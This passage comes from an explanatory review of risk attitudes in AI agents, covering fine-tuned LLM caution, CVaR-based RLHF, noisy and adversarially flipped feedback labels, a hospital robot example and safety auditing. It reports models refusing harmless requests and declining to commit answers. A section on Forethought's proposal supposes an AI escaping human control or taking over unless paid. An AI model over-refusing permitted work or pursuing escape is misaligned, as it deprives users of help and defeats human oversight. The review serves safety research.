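It is also unclear whether the caution resists instructions. When the prompt called the model a risk-loving agent, the untuned version staked more than $8. The version with all three qualities staked nothing, whether the prompt called it risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. In a task with six options, from a sure payment of $28 to a coin flip between $2 and $70, it always picked the second-safest, whatever the instruction. A very risk-averse agent should have taken the sure payment, at least when the prompt told it to be risk-averse, so this version seems more likely to be repeating a fixed answer than avoiding risk.

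The tuning may also have damaged the model, since its score fell from 70% to 17% on a sentiment test and from 33% to 10% on riddles. Instructions still had some effect, moving its self-rating between 4.08 and 6.22. The version tuned only for harmlessness followed instructions on the gamble very well, staking $9 when told to act as a risk-lover and 10 cents when told to act as a risk-averse agent.

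Ouyang and colleagues repeated the full tuning on four other models, including GPT-4o. They estimate that, across all five models, a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduces its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. GPT-4o already gave the approved answer to over 90% of questions, and it hardly changed. Five models are few for such an estimate, especially as Mistral had the largest gain in ethics score and one of the largest falls in risk-taking.

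### What newer models do

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) is the best recent comparison of language models with people. Of the 54 models tested, released between January 2025 and July 2026, 29 answered competently and consistently enough to be compared with 547 people. The 29 models were slightly more risk-averse than the people and varied less.

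Fish and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the kind of test. They used survey questions, lotteries, and dilemmas from people's own lives, such as whether to pay for training and start a new career from the bottom. Most Claude models were fairly risk-tolerant in surveys but risk-averse in lotteries with large prizes. Claude Opus 5 rated its likelihood of whitewater rafting at high water 5 out of 7, yet preferred a certain $30,000 to a 1% chance of $10 million, which is worth $100,000 on average. Grok 4.20 rated the rafting 6 and took the gamble. In lotteries with $10 prizes, models often treated the question as arithmetic and picked the option with the higher average payout, so they looked risk-neutral.

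The surveys predicted how risky a model's advice on the dilemmas would be, but the lotteries did not. Each extra point on the seven-point survey raised the chance that a model would recommend the riskier option by about five percentage points. This complicates research that relies on investment games, including most of Ouyang and colleagues' tasks, because a model that invests cautiously may still advise someone to quit their job.

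Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used investment choices too, and found that all 12 of their models were risk-averse. They scored each portfolio as

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is its standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. The estimates of β ranged from 0.0031 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B). Given a choice between a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 30% and a return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, any model with β below 0.0057 should take the first. By these estimates, Qwen would take the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

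The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results reflect their immediate choices. Those choices also depended on how the options were presented. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

Models may also exaggerate other people's caution. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) had ChatGPT 4o and o1-mini simulate the answers of survey respondents. Both models' answers were more risk-averse than the respondents' own, and switching between English and Chinese changed the simulated risk attitudes.

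### Refusing harmless requests

Outside finance, the most familiar complaint about cautious models is that they refuse harmless requests. Suppose someone asks a medical chatbot what dose of a painkiller is dangerous. A useful answer is worth 1, an answer that helps someone cause harm is worth −99, and a refusal is worth 0. A risk-neutral chatbot would refuse whenever the chance of misuse exceeded 1%. If two in every hundred askers had bad intentions, it would also refuse the 98 who didn't.

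As with the hospital robot, a model may refuse often because harm carries a high penalty or because it overestimates the danger. Frequent refusals therefore don't prove that the model is risk-averse.

Ouyang and colleagues asked only harmless questions, so their data incidentally measure this problem. The untuned Mistral declined to name its risk attitude in 11 of 100 trials, while the tuned versions never declined. On the gamble, however, the five fully tuned models gave no usable stake in about 15% of 2,500 trials. The researchers had run more trials because tuning made some models more reluctant to commit to a level of risk.

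Newer models seem more willing to answer questions of this kind. GPT 5.6 Terra told Fish and colleagues that it had no personal preferences and could not take a skydiving class, then rated its likelihood of taking one as 3 out of 7. But their prompt asked models to imagine themselves in the situation, and a hypothetical skydiving class is a much easier test of willingness to answer than an innocent question about poisons.

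### Where the caution comes from

The caution could come from the people who label answers, from the instructions they receive, or from the training method. Ouyang and colleagues showed that labellers aren't necessary to produce it. They trained Mistral to imitate approved answers, without preference labels or a reward model, so their result concerns only the first stage of what developers usually call human feedback.

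The versions tuned on helpfulness or honesty questions still called themselves risk-averse, even though the word "risk" appeared only in some of the harmlessness questions. One possible explanation is that approved answers of all three kinds sound like they come from a careful, responsible person, and the model extends that character to questions about money.

Training doesn't have to make a model more cautious. Buchanan and Foster tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between portfolios with the odds implied by a target β. The model's original β was 0.009, and the targets were 0.0001 and 0.0045, so both tuned versions should have become bolder. On portfolios outside the training set, their measured values were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals. The published standard errors imply that neither does, but misses of 13% and 1% matter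 little in practice.

The direction of the shift therefore seems to depend mainly on what the training examples reward. How much labellers' own attitudes to risk contribute to a commercial model's caution is still unclear. If a company tells its labellers to prefer the safer answer when in doubt, even bold people will produce cautious labels. None of these experiments separated the two influences, which would require varying the labellers and their instructions independently, then training otherwise identical models on the results.

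### Training on the worst answers

Developers can also choose a risk attitude deliberately. Ordinary RLHF maximises the average reward, so many good answers can make up for a few terrible ones. Suppose one model gives answers worth 9 in 95% of cases and −10 in the other 5%, while a second model's answers are always worth 7. The first model has the higher average, at 8.05. But the second does much better on CVaR at α = 0.1, which is the average of the worst tenth of answers, scoring 7 against the first model's −0.5.

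Risk-averse RLHF, a method from 2024, uses conditional value at risk (CVaR). For each prompt, it maximises the average reward of the worst fraction α of answers, after deducting a penalty for drifting from the original model. The designer has to fix α before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) removed that restriction by making α an input to the finished model.

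The method adds five sets of adjustments to the model's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words. A small network turns the chosen α into a mixture of the five. During training, the method samples different values of α and rewards the model according to the value sampled. The additions increase the number of parameters by about 1%.

Liu and colleagues trained the model at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at values in between. The table gives results for two tasks at two of these values. The first task is to avoid harmful answers, and the second is to complete film reviews positively. Each score is the average for the worst fraction α of answers, and higher is better.

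| Model | Harm avoidance: α = 0.2 / 0.8 | Positive reviews: α = 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −2.83 / −2.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| Original, with α stated in the prompt | 0.98 / 1.63 | 0.58 / 0.67 |
| Trained at α = 0.1 only | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 only | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 / 9.19 | 0.67 / 0.90 |

Stating a risk level in the prompt was far less effective than training. The model trained at α = 0.9, a nearly average objective, scored almost as well as the others on the broad measure, but its worst answers were much more harmful.

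The adjustable model matched or beat each of the fixed models in the table, but on harm avoidance its advantage over the model trained at α = 0.1 was smaller than the variation between training runs at every test value. An adjustable model is unnecessary if one cautious setting is best everywhere. The results on reviews are better evidence that adjustability is useful, because the cautious model lost some of its broader performance there, although those results also varied a lot between runs.

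The harm score doesn't measure usefulness, so it cannot show whether the safer models had become unhelpful. A model that refused everything might do well on it. The main tests also used a model with 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, but Liu and colleagues report comparable results for models with up to 8 billion.

A related method, Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization, needs no separate reward model. It applies a nested risk measure as the model writes each piece of text, mainly to keep the model close to its original behaviour. As with CVaR fine-tuning, the caution applies to the model's own text, so a chatbot could be extremely averse to writing something toxic and still recommend a reckless investment.

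#### One attitude for everybody

Advice about investments or careers also raises the question of whose attitude to risk the model should use. Liu, Tang and colleagues worked on fitting models to individual risk profiles instead of one general standard in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025). Fish and colleagues' results suggest that models don't adapt to individuals by themselves. They surveyed the people who wrote the dilemmas and found no detectable link between a writer's attitude to risk and how often the models recommended the riskier option to that writer.

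The models received only the dilemma, not the survey answers, so they may have had little information to use. Still, if Nate and Kate described the same career change in similar words, they would probably get the same advice, even though only Nate likes to gamble.

### Making an AI too cautious to rebel

The research organisation Forethought wants developers to make AIs risk-averse on purpose, as protection in case an AI turns out to have the wrong goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of an AI that wants to make paperclips. The AI has little to lose by trying to escape human control, because people would modify it or shut it down if it pursued its goal openly. Paying it for its work would give it something to lose. But if the AI is risk-neutral and thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of success, the payment would have to exceed half the resources in the universe to deter it.

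Forethought therefore proposes training AIs to value each extra dollar less than the one before, according to the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and a sets its risk aversion. A larger a means more caution, the opposite of α in CVaR. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because a given gamble looks equally attractive at any level of wealth. An AI with this function would not become bolder as its savings grew.

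Forethought's main example uses a = 0.01. A successful rebellion brings almost unlimited wealth, but utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of success is worth 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the promised amount x and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to be above 100 × ln 51, or $393.18. Forethought rounds this up to $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

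Much of this depends on whether the AI trusts that it will be paid. $82 would be enough if it thought there was a 90% chance of payment, but no sum would be enough if it thought payment was no more likely than a successful rebellion.

Forethought's proposal works because the AI gives almost no extra value to enormous gains. Such an AI could prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe, which seems absurd. Rabin's calibration theorem predicts this kind of preference, which would be a defect in a hospital robot.

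#### Objections to the proposal

The most serious limitation is that small payments wouldn't restrain very powerful AIs, which might be almost certain that a rebellion would succeed. Forethought accepts this, but replies that weaker AIs will come first and would have reason to doubt their chances, since an apparent opportunity to escape might be a test. People could pay these AIs to reveal any bad goals and to help make later systems safe. This reply is reasonable only if that stage lasts long enough for people to make and keep the deals.

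Developers also can't set an AI's preferences precisely, but Forethought argues that they don't need to, because a very wide range of values of a would work. With a = 0.000001, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about sums of around $1,000, but about $3.9 million would buy its cooperation in the main example. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a low price for the work of a superhuman AI. Buchanan and Foster's tuning experiment gives this argument some support, but only for single-letter choices between portfolios. It doesn't show that the same attitude to risk would persist in an AI considering whether to escape.

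Designers have to avoid too much risk aversion as well as too little, because a very risk-averse AI might steal a small sum it was almost sure to get away with instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if its risk-aversion parameter, a, is 0.01, but steals if a is above about 0.07.

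The underinvestment that worries Ouyang and colleagues also raises the question of whether such an AI would be useful. Forethought points out that most people are risk-averse about money and don't fully share their employers' goals, but still do useful work for pay. The comparison is strongest when the AI's own wealth doesn't depend on the risks it takes for its employer. An AI whose pay rose and fell with its client's profits might invest the client's money very cautiously.

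#### Caution about money and caution about people

Because of that separation between the AI's own wealth and its work, an agent that is risk-averse about money also may not be careful about physical harm. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) tests how far risk attitudes carry over between settings by comparing models' investment choices with how they fly a drone through wind and obstacles. Only some models were consistent. Claude Opus 5 was enthusiastic about rafting but cautious about lotteries, which also suggests that a test with money can be a poor guide to how a model treats physical risk.

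Forethought's proposal builds the separation into the utility function, which contains only the AI's wealth. Suppose the hospital robot had this function with a = 0.01 and received the same wage for either route. The danger to patients would not affect its utility, so its risk aversion would give it no reason to avoid the corridor. If the hospital instead deducted each trip's cost in dollars from the robot's pay, the corridor would be as bad for the robot as a certain loss of $11.73, so it would take the long route, which costs $10. The patients' safety would then depend on the hospital detecting every collision and charging the robot enough for it.

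## What happens when the labels or the designer's numbers are wrong?

When hospital staff compare clips of the delivery robot, some of their labels will be wrong. A tired nurse may press the wrong button, which adds random noise. If most of the staff underrate an injury because they have never seen the robot cause one, their labels will be systematically biased. Somebody who wants faster deliveries may change labels on purpose. Designers also make mistakes when they estimate a collision probability or list the hazards a robot must avoid.

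### Random errors

Collecting more labels usually reduces random noise. If raters' errors are independent, four times as many labels halve the typical error of an average.

Large penalties are an exception. Suppose every rater prefers a quick trip to a collision, but each presses the wrong button 1% of the time. About 99% of the labels will then favour the quick trip, and the standard preference model will put a collision only 4.6 points below it. Without the slips, the gap would have no limit. The same slips hardly affect a close comparison. A 73% majority for a quick trip over a detour falls to about 72.5%, which leaves the gap at roughly one point. Random slips therefore make a collision look less bad relative to a detour, however many labels the hospital collects.

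Developers can account for raters' mistakes when they fit the reward model. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that filter out suspect labels or correct the training objective for flipped ones. But developers cannot tell from the labels on one comparison whether 1% of raters chose the collision by mistake or really preferred it, so they need other evidence about how often raters make mistakes.

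### Answers that depend on the question

To learn the staff's risk attitude as well as their costs, the hospital has to ask them about gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues reviewed the usual ways of asking and advise against relying on hypothetical choices. People's answers to such questions predict their real choices poorly, and different methods give conflicting results even about which of two people is more cautious.

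The best-known evidence on real and hypothetical choices comes from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). They gave 212 people a list of ten choices between a safe gamble, which paid $2.00 or $1.60, and a risky one, which paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payment rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person would pick the safe gamble four times and then switch, so more safe choices mean more caution.

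Holt and Laury then multiplied all the payments by 20, 50 or 90. Some people faced these large payments only hypothetically, some only for real, and some both ways. The table gives the average number of safe choices for the last group.

| Size of large payments | People | Small real payments | Large hypothetical payments | Large real payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 93 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
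| 50 times | 19 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| 90 times | 18 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

Raising the stakes made people much more cautious when the money was real, but made almost no difference when it was hypothetical. Of the 93 people in the first row, 44 made more safe choices when the money was real, 42 made the same number and 7 made fewer. At the highest stakes, six of the 18 people took the risky option only when it was certain to pay $346.50 rather than $9. Holt and Laury conclude that people typically underestimate how far they will go to avoid risk.

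Everyone who did both tasks answered the hypothetical questions first, which might have influenced their later answers. Holt and Laury compared them with people who had faced only one kind of large payment and found no sign of this. However, the groups with the highest stakes were small, and not every later experiment has found a gap between paid and unpaid answers. The gap's size is therefore uncertain, but its direction in this experiment is dangerous because an agent tuned on hypothetical gambles would take more risks than the same people do when the stakes are real. If nurses' answers to a questionnaire implied α = 0.7 and their real decisions implied α = 0.5, the robot would enter the corridor with the first value but stay out with the second.

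The hospital also cannot easily close this gap. Economists can pay people according to their choices, but a hospital cannot ethically stage real gambles with its patients' safety.

#### The same people, measured differently

The method used to measure risk preferences still influences the results when people are paid. In *The Fourfold Pattern of Risk Attitudes in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund offered students real gambles with a 10%, 40% or 80% chance of winning or losing $20. In one task, the students stated the most they would pay to play a gamble with a possible gain or to avoid one with a possible loss. As prospect theory predicts, their prices showed risk seeking when a gain was unlikely or a loss was likely, and risk aversion when a gain was likely or a loss was unlikely.

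In the other task, the same students chose between each gamble and a sure payment equal to its average. Their decisions looked no different from random choice. The students could then review all twelve answers together and change any of them, but the difference between the tasks remained. Harbaugh and colleagues suspect that setting a price takes more mental effort than choosing, which may exaggerate departures from the gamble's average. Software would therefore have good evidence for a prospect-theory model like Ratliff and Mazumdar's if it learned from the prices, but none if it learned from the choices.

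*The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* (Holzmeister and Stefan, 2020) compared four paid methods of measuring risk aversion in 198 students. One was a list like Holt and Laury's. In another, participants decided how many of 100 boxes to collect, knowing that one box hid a bomb that would wipe out their winnings if they collected it. Holzmeister and Stefan converted each answer into a range of possible values for one risk-aversion parameter, then checked whether the ranges from different methods overlapped.

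The four methods form six pairs, and on average a person's ranges overlapped in only 2.8 of them, compared with 1.3 for purely random answers. The researchers also simulated people by drawing each method's answer independently from those that participants had given, and the results looked much like the real data. A person's answer on one method therefore predicted little about their answer on another, although the correlations between methods were positive (0.22 to 0.37).

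The average estimate of risk aversion also depended on the method, ranging from 0.39 to 0.84 across the four, where a higher number means more caution. With the utility curve that Holzmeister and Stefan used, a coin flip between €1 and €100 is worth a guaranteed €35 at 0.39 and only €15 at 0.84. A financial assistant might therefore reject an investment under one method that it would accept for the same client under another.

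The methods also rank people differently, so a designer can't correct for the choice of method by adjusting everyone's score by the same amount. Holzmeister and Stefan review earlier studies that report about 90 correlations between pairs of methods, ranging from −0.33 to 0.86. The lowest comes from an experiment by Isaac and James, who compared bids in an auction with prices for gambles and found that the order of participants from boldest to most cautious changed.

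To test whether confusion explained these inconsistencies, Holzmeister and Stefan asked participants how risky they thought each of their own decisions was. On average, people rated their choices as riskier in the tasks where they had taken more risk, so they seem to have known what they were doing. People with better numeracy or a better understanding of the tasks also didn't give more stable answers. If people deliberately take different risks in different settings, there may be no single α for a robot to learn. The hospital would have to ask about decisions as similar as possible to the robot's own, as Clatterbuck and colleagues also recommend.

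#### What half a million people's answers show

The largest body of evidence comes from *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people in long-running surveys. The measures record how willing people say they are to take risks, how often they say they do risky things such as smoking, or which gambles or investments they choose.

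A measure's reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. The estimates were 0.61 for stated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for the frequency of risky behaviour, and only 0.25 for the questions about gambles and investments, which economists designed to measure risk attitudes precisely. About three-quarters of the differences between people's scores on a typical gambling task were therefore noise.

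Different measures also agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.17. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites a convention that two measures of the same thing should correlate by at least 0.5. Measures of stated willingness came closest, correlating at 0.41 with one another, but correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or lower. Noise doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. Asking a nurse to judge a hundred gambles instead of ten would give a steadier score, but probably not one that matched her behaviour on the ward.

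Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that developers ask users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then assign them to one of five broad categories instead of calculating an exact parameter. The agent can then adjust to a user's behaviour in one setting without applying that adjustment in other settings. They cite German research that combined a survey of 22,000 people with separate experiments, in which answers to this kind of question predicted how people gambled with real money.

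The findings of Bagaïni and colleagues support only part of this argument. People's stated willingness to take risks is relatively stable, but its average correlation with their behaviour in gambles is too low to predict much about what a particular person will do. A stable answer can also be consistently wrong, as with the drivers who misjudged their own driving style. The evidence seems to justify about five broad categories and no finer detail. Even a perfect measure of caution wouldn't show whether the caution came from a person's costs, beliefs or risk attitude.

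### Errors that raters share

If one group of raters is biased, a developer might add others, such as outside experts or a second AI model. Shi and colleagues calculated how much this can help. In their model, an agent carries out K runs, and each of M sources labels every run by comparing it with a reference run. A source's probability of preferring the agent's run can differ from an ideal rater's, but for each source these differences add up to at most ω over all K runs.

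They measure the damage as regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. Apart from constants and slowly growing factors, their algorithm's regret is at most

√(K/M) + ω

Adding sources reduces only the part of the expression that comes from random noise. With 10,000 runs and ω = 50, the expression gives 150 for one source, 70 for 25 sources and 60 for 100. No number of sources would bring it below 50. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ω in the worst case. An algorithm that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can do far worse, with regret of around ω√K, or 5,000 in this example. These figures show how the regret grows and are not forecasts for a real system.

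The guarantee is useful only if the bias is small or temporary. An ω of 50 over 10,000 runs allows an average difference of half a percentage point. If the staff's probabilities were off by five points on every comparison, ω would be 500 after 10,000 runs and 5,000 after 100,000, so the guaranteed regret per run would never fall towards zero. If a hospital's staff all underrate injuries, hiring more raters with the same experience would help little. Accident records or the views of injured patients would help more because they are less likely to contain the same error.

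### Deliberate flips

An attacker who chooses which labels to change can do more damage than random errors. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, September 2026) studies this problem for an agent that minimises tail risk. The designer fixes α, and the reward comes from people's comparisons. After each run, one person says whether it was better than a fixed reference run. The attacker sees the person's honest answer and can flip it, up to C times in K runs. The agent sees only the resulting label but knows an upper limit on C.

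Regret here is the total shortfall in CVaR compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants, slowly growing factors and smaller terms, Ni and Lai prove that it is at most

(d/κ) × √(K/α) + d × C / (κ × α)

The reward is a weighted sum of d known features of a run, such as its length and the number of collisions. κ measures how strongly people's preferences respond to a difference in reward, so each label carries less information when κ is small. The left-hand term measures how much the noise in honest labels hurts learning, and the right-hand term measures the extra damage from flipped labels.

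If the designer makes the agent more cautious by lowering α from 1 to 0.1, the noise term grows by a factor of about 3.2 and the flip term by a factor of 10. The flip term grows more because CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad run by up to 1/α, and an adversary can concentrate the flips on labels that determine how bad the worst runs look. Ordinary noise affects runs of every kind, so much of it falls where the weight is low. The formula is an upper limit, however, and Ni and Lai do not rule out that a better algorithm could reduce the amplification.

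#### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Their defence limits the influence of any single label. A flipped label does most damage when the agent has seen few similar comparisons, because there is little other evidence to outweigh it. Before each label arrives, the algorithm therefore calculates an uncertainty score u, which is high if earlier comparisons say little about that run's combination of features. It then gives the label the weight

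w = min(1, χ/u)

where χ is a threshold set in advance. With χ = 0.5, a familiar comparison with u = 0.25 gets full weight, and an unfamiliar one with u = 2 gets a weight of 0.25. The product of weight and uncertainty never exceeds χ, so C flips can distort the estimate by at most χ × C on the algorithm's scale. The algorithm widens its range of plausible rewards by that amount. It then chooses the policy with the best CVaR under the most favourable reward in the range.

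Both steps could cause problems in a hospital. Collisions are rare, so the first correct labels about them would get high uncertainty scores and therefore little weight. An agent that assumes the most favourable plausible reward might also try the corridor until the labels showed that it was a bad choice. Regret measures the loss from such experiments but does not prevent them. The approach is therefore better suited to a simulator than to an occupied ward.

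#### A very small test

Ni and Lai tested the method on a tiny simulated problem where the agent picks one of nine controllers and then reaches one of four outcomes. They set α to 0.2 and let an adversary flip 20 labels in 6,000 runs. They ran ten trials of each of four kinds of attack. They compared the method with a version that also allowed for flips but gave every label full weight.

| Method | Regret, outcome probabilities known | Regret, outcome probabilities learned |
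|---|---|---|
| Uncertain labels get less weight | 2,603–2,700 | 3,559–3,630 |
| Every label gets full weight | 5,367–5,505 | 5,943–6,026 |

The ranges are for average regret under the four attacks. Reducing the weight of uncertain labels cut regret by about half when the agent knew the probability of each outcome, and by about 40% when it had to learn those probabilities too.

A third method, which assumed no labels were flipped, sometimes had lower regret than both. It considered a narrower range of rewards, so it wasted fewer runs exploring. But its guarantee failed as the number of flips increased. With known probabilities, the true reward stayed inside the method's range throughout in eight of ten trials with 60 flips, and in none with 80 flips, or 1.3% of labels. An agent can therefore perform well in a short test even though the range it relies on is wrong, so such a test is a poor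 reason to trust it to avoid rare accidents.

The defence also needs a valid upper limit on C, which an attacker is unlikely to disclose. The guarantee fails if the designer sets the limit too low, while too high a limit slows learning because the agent discounts honest labels. A shared bias could exceed any reasonable limit because it may affect nearly every comparison that involves a collision.

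### The same mistakes in the hospital corridor

Suppose the hospital robot minimises CVaR at α = 0.1 and learns its costs from labels. With the correct costs, the corridor scores 35 and the long route 10. If the labels put the cost of a trip with a collision at 25 instead of 155, the corridor's score becomes

(0.02 × 25 + 0.08 × 5) / 0.1 = 9

and the robot takes the short route. It is still minimising CVaR correctly at the α that the designer chose.

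Ordinary rater mistakes can cause an error of about this size without an attacker. If raters make mistakes 1% of the time, a collision ends up 4.6 points below a quick trip. If a detour is one point below a quick trip, and that point equals 5 units of cost, a trip with a collision has a cost of 28. The corridor then scores 9.6, again low enough for the robot to take it.

An attacker could change the robot's decision by flipping very few labels. If 999 of 1,000 labels favour a quick trip over a collision, the gap is 6.9 points, the corridor scores 11.9 and the robot stays out. Flipping nine of those labels leaves 990 in favour of the quick trip, which cuts the gap to 4.6 points and sends the robot into the corridor.

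A smaller α gives some protection. Even with a collision cost of 25, the robot would take the long route at any α below 0.08. But if the labels set the collision cost below 10, the cost of the long route, no α would make the robot take the long route, because CVaR can never exceed the highest cost in the distribution it is computed from.

#### When the probability is wrong

Now suppose the labels are right, but the designer's model puts the collision probability at 1% instead of 2%. The corridor scores

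(0.01 × 155 + 0.09 × 5) / 0.1 = 20

and the robot still takes the long route. This doesn't mean that wrong labels are more dangerous than wrong models. The labels understated the extra cost of a collision by a factor of 7.5, while the model understated its probability by a factor of only 2. The score depends on the product of the two, so the robot would switch to the corridor if either were too low by a factor of more than six.

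CVaR amplifies errors in probabilities as well as in labels. Ni and Lai give the example of a run that returns either 0 or 1. If the chance of a 0 is at most α, a small error in that chance changes CVaR by the error divided by α. In the corridor, an error of one percentage point changes the average cost by 1.5 and CVaR by 15.

CVaR also widens the gap between the two routes, so its greater sensitivity doesn't necessarily make the decision more fragile. A risk-neutral robot whose designer has raised the cost of a trip with a collision to 300 also takes the long route, because its average cost in the corridor is 10.9. If its model underestimates the collision probability by half, though, that average falls to about 8 and the robot takes the corridor. The CVaR robot has a larger margin for this error.

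Overestimating risk makes the robot too slow. If the hospital widened the corridor and the true collision probability fell to 0.1%, the corridor would score 6.5 and the robot should use it. If the model's estimate stayed at 0.5%, the score would be 12.5 and the robot would make an unnecessary detour on every trip.

#### Limits that ignore the labels

A chance constraint on measured collisions avoids the problem of wrong labels. Suppose the hospital allows a collision on at most 1.5% of trips and uses the robot's bumper sensor to count collisions. The corridor's true collision rate is 2%, so the constraint rules it out, whatever severity the labels assign to a collision.

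The constraint does depend on the probability, however. If the probability is wrongly set to 1% in the designer's model, the corridor meets the limit. The robot then compares average costs of 6.5 and 10 and takes the corridor. The constraint therefore fails because of the same error that left the CVaR robot's choice unchanged.

A careful hospital could make the same mistake by chance. If the true collision rate is 2%, the hospital has about a 40% chance of seeing at most one collision in 100 test trips, which would suggest a rate of 1% or less. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%, it would need about 200 trips without a collision. The sensor must also detect every collision, including a light knock to someone's ankle.

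A strict shield blocks the corridor if people in its model can step out too fast for the robot to stop, regardless of the labels or collision rates. But it protects only against hazards in its specification. Suppose a third route, as quick as the corridor, runs through a ward where oxygen hoses trail across the floor. On one trip in fifty, the robot catches a hose and harms a patient as badly as a collision would. If the specification only forbids hitting people, the shield lets the robot through every time, and the proof that the robot never breaks its specification is still correct.

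Labels can help with this kind of omission. Raters who watch a clip of the robot pulling out a hose will probably mark it down, even if no designer thought of hoses. If the robot learns correctly how bad the accident is and how often it happens, the ward scores 35 and a CVaR robot avoids it. But raters can only judge such a clip if a patient has already been harmed or somebody has put hoses in the simulator.

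The table shows which route each design takes after each mistake. The CVaR robot learns its costs from labels, and the other two designs apply only the limits described above.

| Mistake | CVaR at α = 0.1 | At most 1.5% collisions | Shield against hitting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels put a collision at 25 | Corridor | Long route | Long route |
| Model halves the collision probability | Long route | Corridor | Long route |
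| Rules omit hoses, but raters have seen the harm | Long route | Ward | Ward |

Different settings would have changed some of these results. With α = 0.05, the CVaR robot would have stayed out of the corridor despite the wrong labels, and with a limit of 0.5%, the chance constraint would have kept the robot out despite the wrong probability. Tightening the collision limit would not have kept the robot out of the ward, because a snagged hose does not count as a collision.

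## Can an outsider check how cautious the agent is?

Wrong labels and wrong collision estimates do less harm if somebody finds them early. Regulators and accident investigators have to look for them from outside, often with little more to examine than the robot, its maker's documents and perhaps a patient's injuries. Auditing the robot's caution takes three checks: reading the stated risk rule, confirming that the robot follows it, and tracing a particular decision back to its cause. A design can do well on one check and badly on the others.

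### Reading the rule

Chance constraints are the easiest to read. A constraint such as "At most 1.5% of trips may end in a collision" specifies both the event and the limit. The auditor only has to ask what counts as a collision and whether the limit applies to each trip or to a whole year.

CVaR takes more work. To convert α into a tolerated rate of harm, the auditor has to know which convention the maker uses, which costs go into the total, how long an episode lasts, and whether the robot applies the measure once or at every step.

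To check a shield, an auditor has to read the model of the surroundings as well as the specification. A learned risk attitude usually isn't written down. It depends on the weights of a neural network, and no single weight corresponds to α.

### Proving that a car keeps its distance

Even when an outsider can read an agent's rule, the agent may not follow it. For shields, a mathematical proof can largely settle whether it does. For example, Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked RSS, Mobileye's rule for following distance, with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion.

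Their model lets both cars accelerate or brake freely within fixed limits while the gap is at least the RSS distance. When the gap is shorter, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder. The proof uses a condition that stays true throughout the drive: if the rear car braked at b_min from that moment on and the front car at b_max, the rear car would still stop behind the front one. This condition holds at the start, every control cycle preserves it, and the cars cannot collide while it holds. The theorem therefore covers any controller that stays within the limits, whether it was hand-written or learned.

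Strauss and Mitsch also proved that if the required gap were any shorter, some permitted behaviour would end in a crash. So RSS is exactly as cautious as its assumptions require. They proved the same two results for cars driving towards each other in one lane, where both have to brake.

To connect the theorem to software, they showed how to prove that a specific controller stays within the model's limits and how to translate it into Python without losing the guarantee, though the translation treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. They also derived runtime monitors, which compare each step of a drive with the model and raise an alarm when the two disagree. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started braking, and the rear car hit the front one. The monitor raised the alarm at that time step and identified the condition the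 controller had broken.

An auditor needs the monitor as well as the theorem, because the theorem does not apply to a drive that departs from the model. Strauss and Mitsch have not proved anything about sideways movement, and their model leaves out tyre friction.

### Roads that break the assumptions

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) explain in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that friction is a serious omission. Their research was part of a joint project with Intel, which then owned Mobileye. A tyre's grip equals the friction coefficient multiplied by the force pressing the car onto the road. On a descent that force is smaller, and gravity also pulls the car forwards. Turning uses some of the grip, and brakes lose power when they overheat or get wet.

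Intel's starting value for b_min is 4 m/s². If the friction coefficient is 0.5, which is plausible on a wet road, a car on the flat can brake at up to 4.9 m/s². On a 10% descent, the maximum is

9.81 × (0.5 × 0.995 − 0.0995) ≈ 3.9 m/s²

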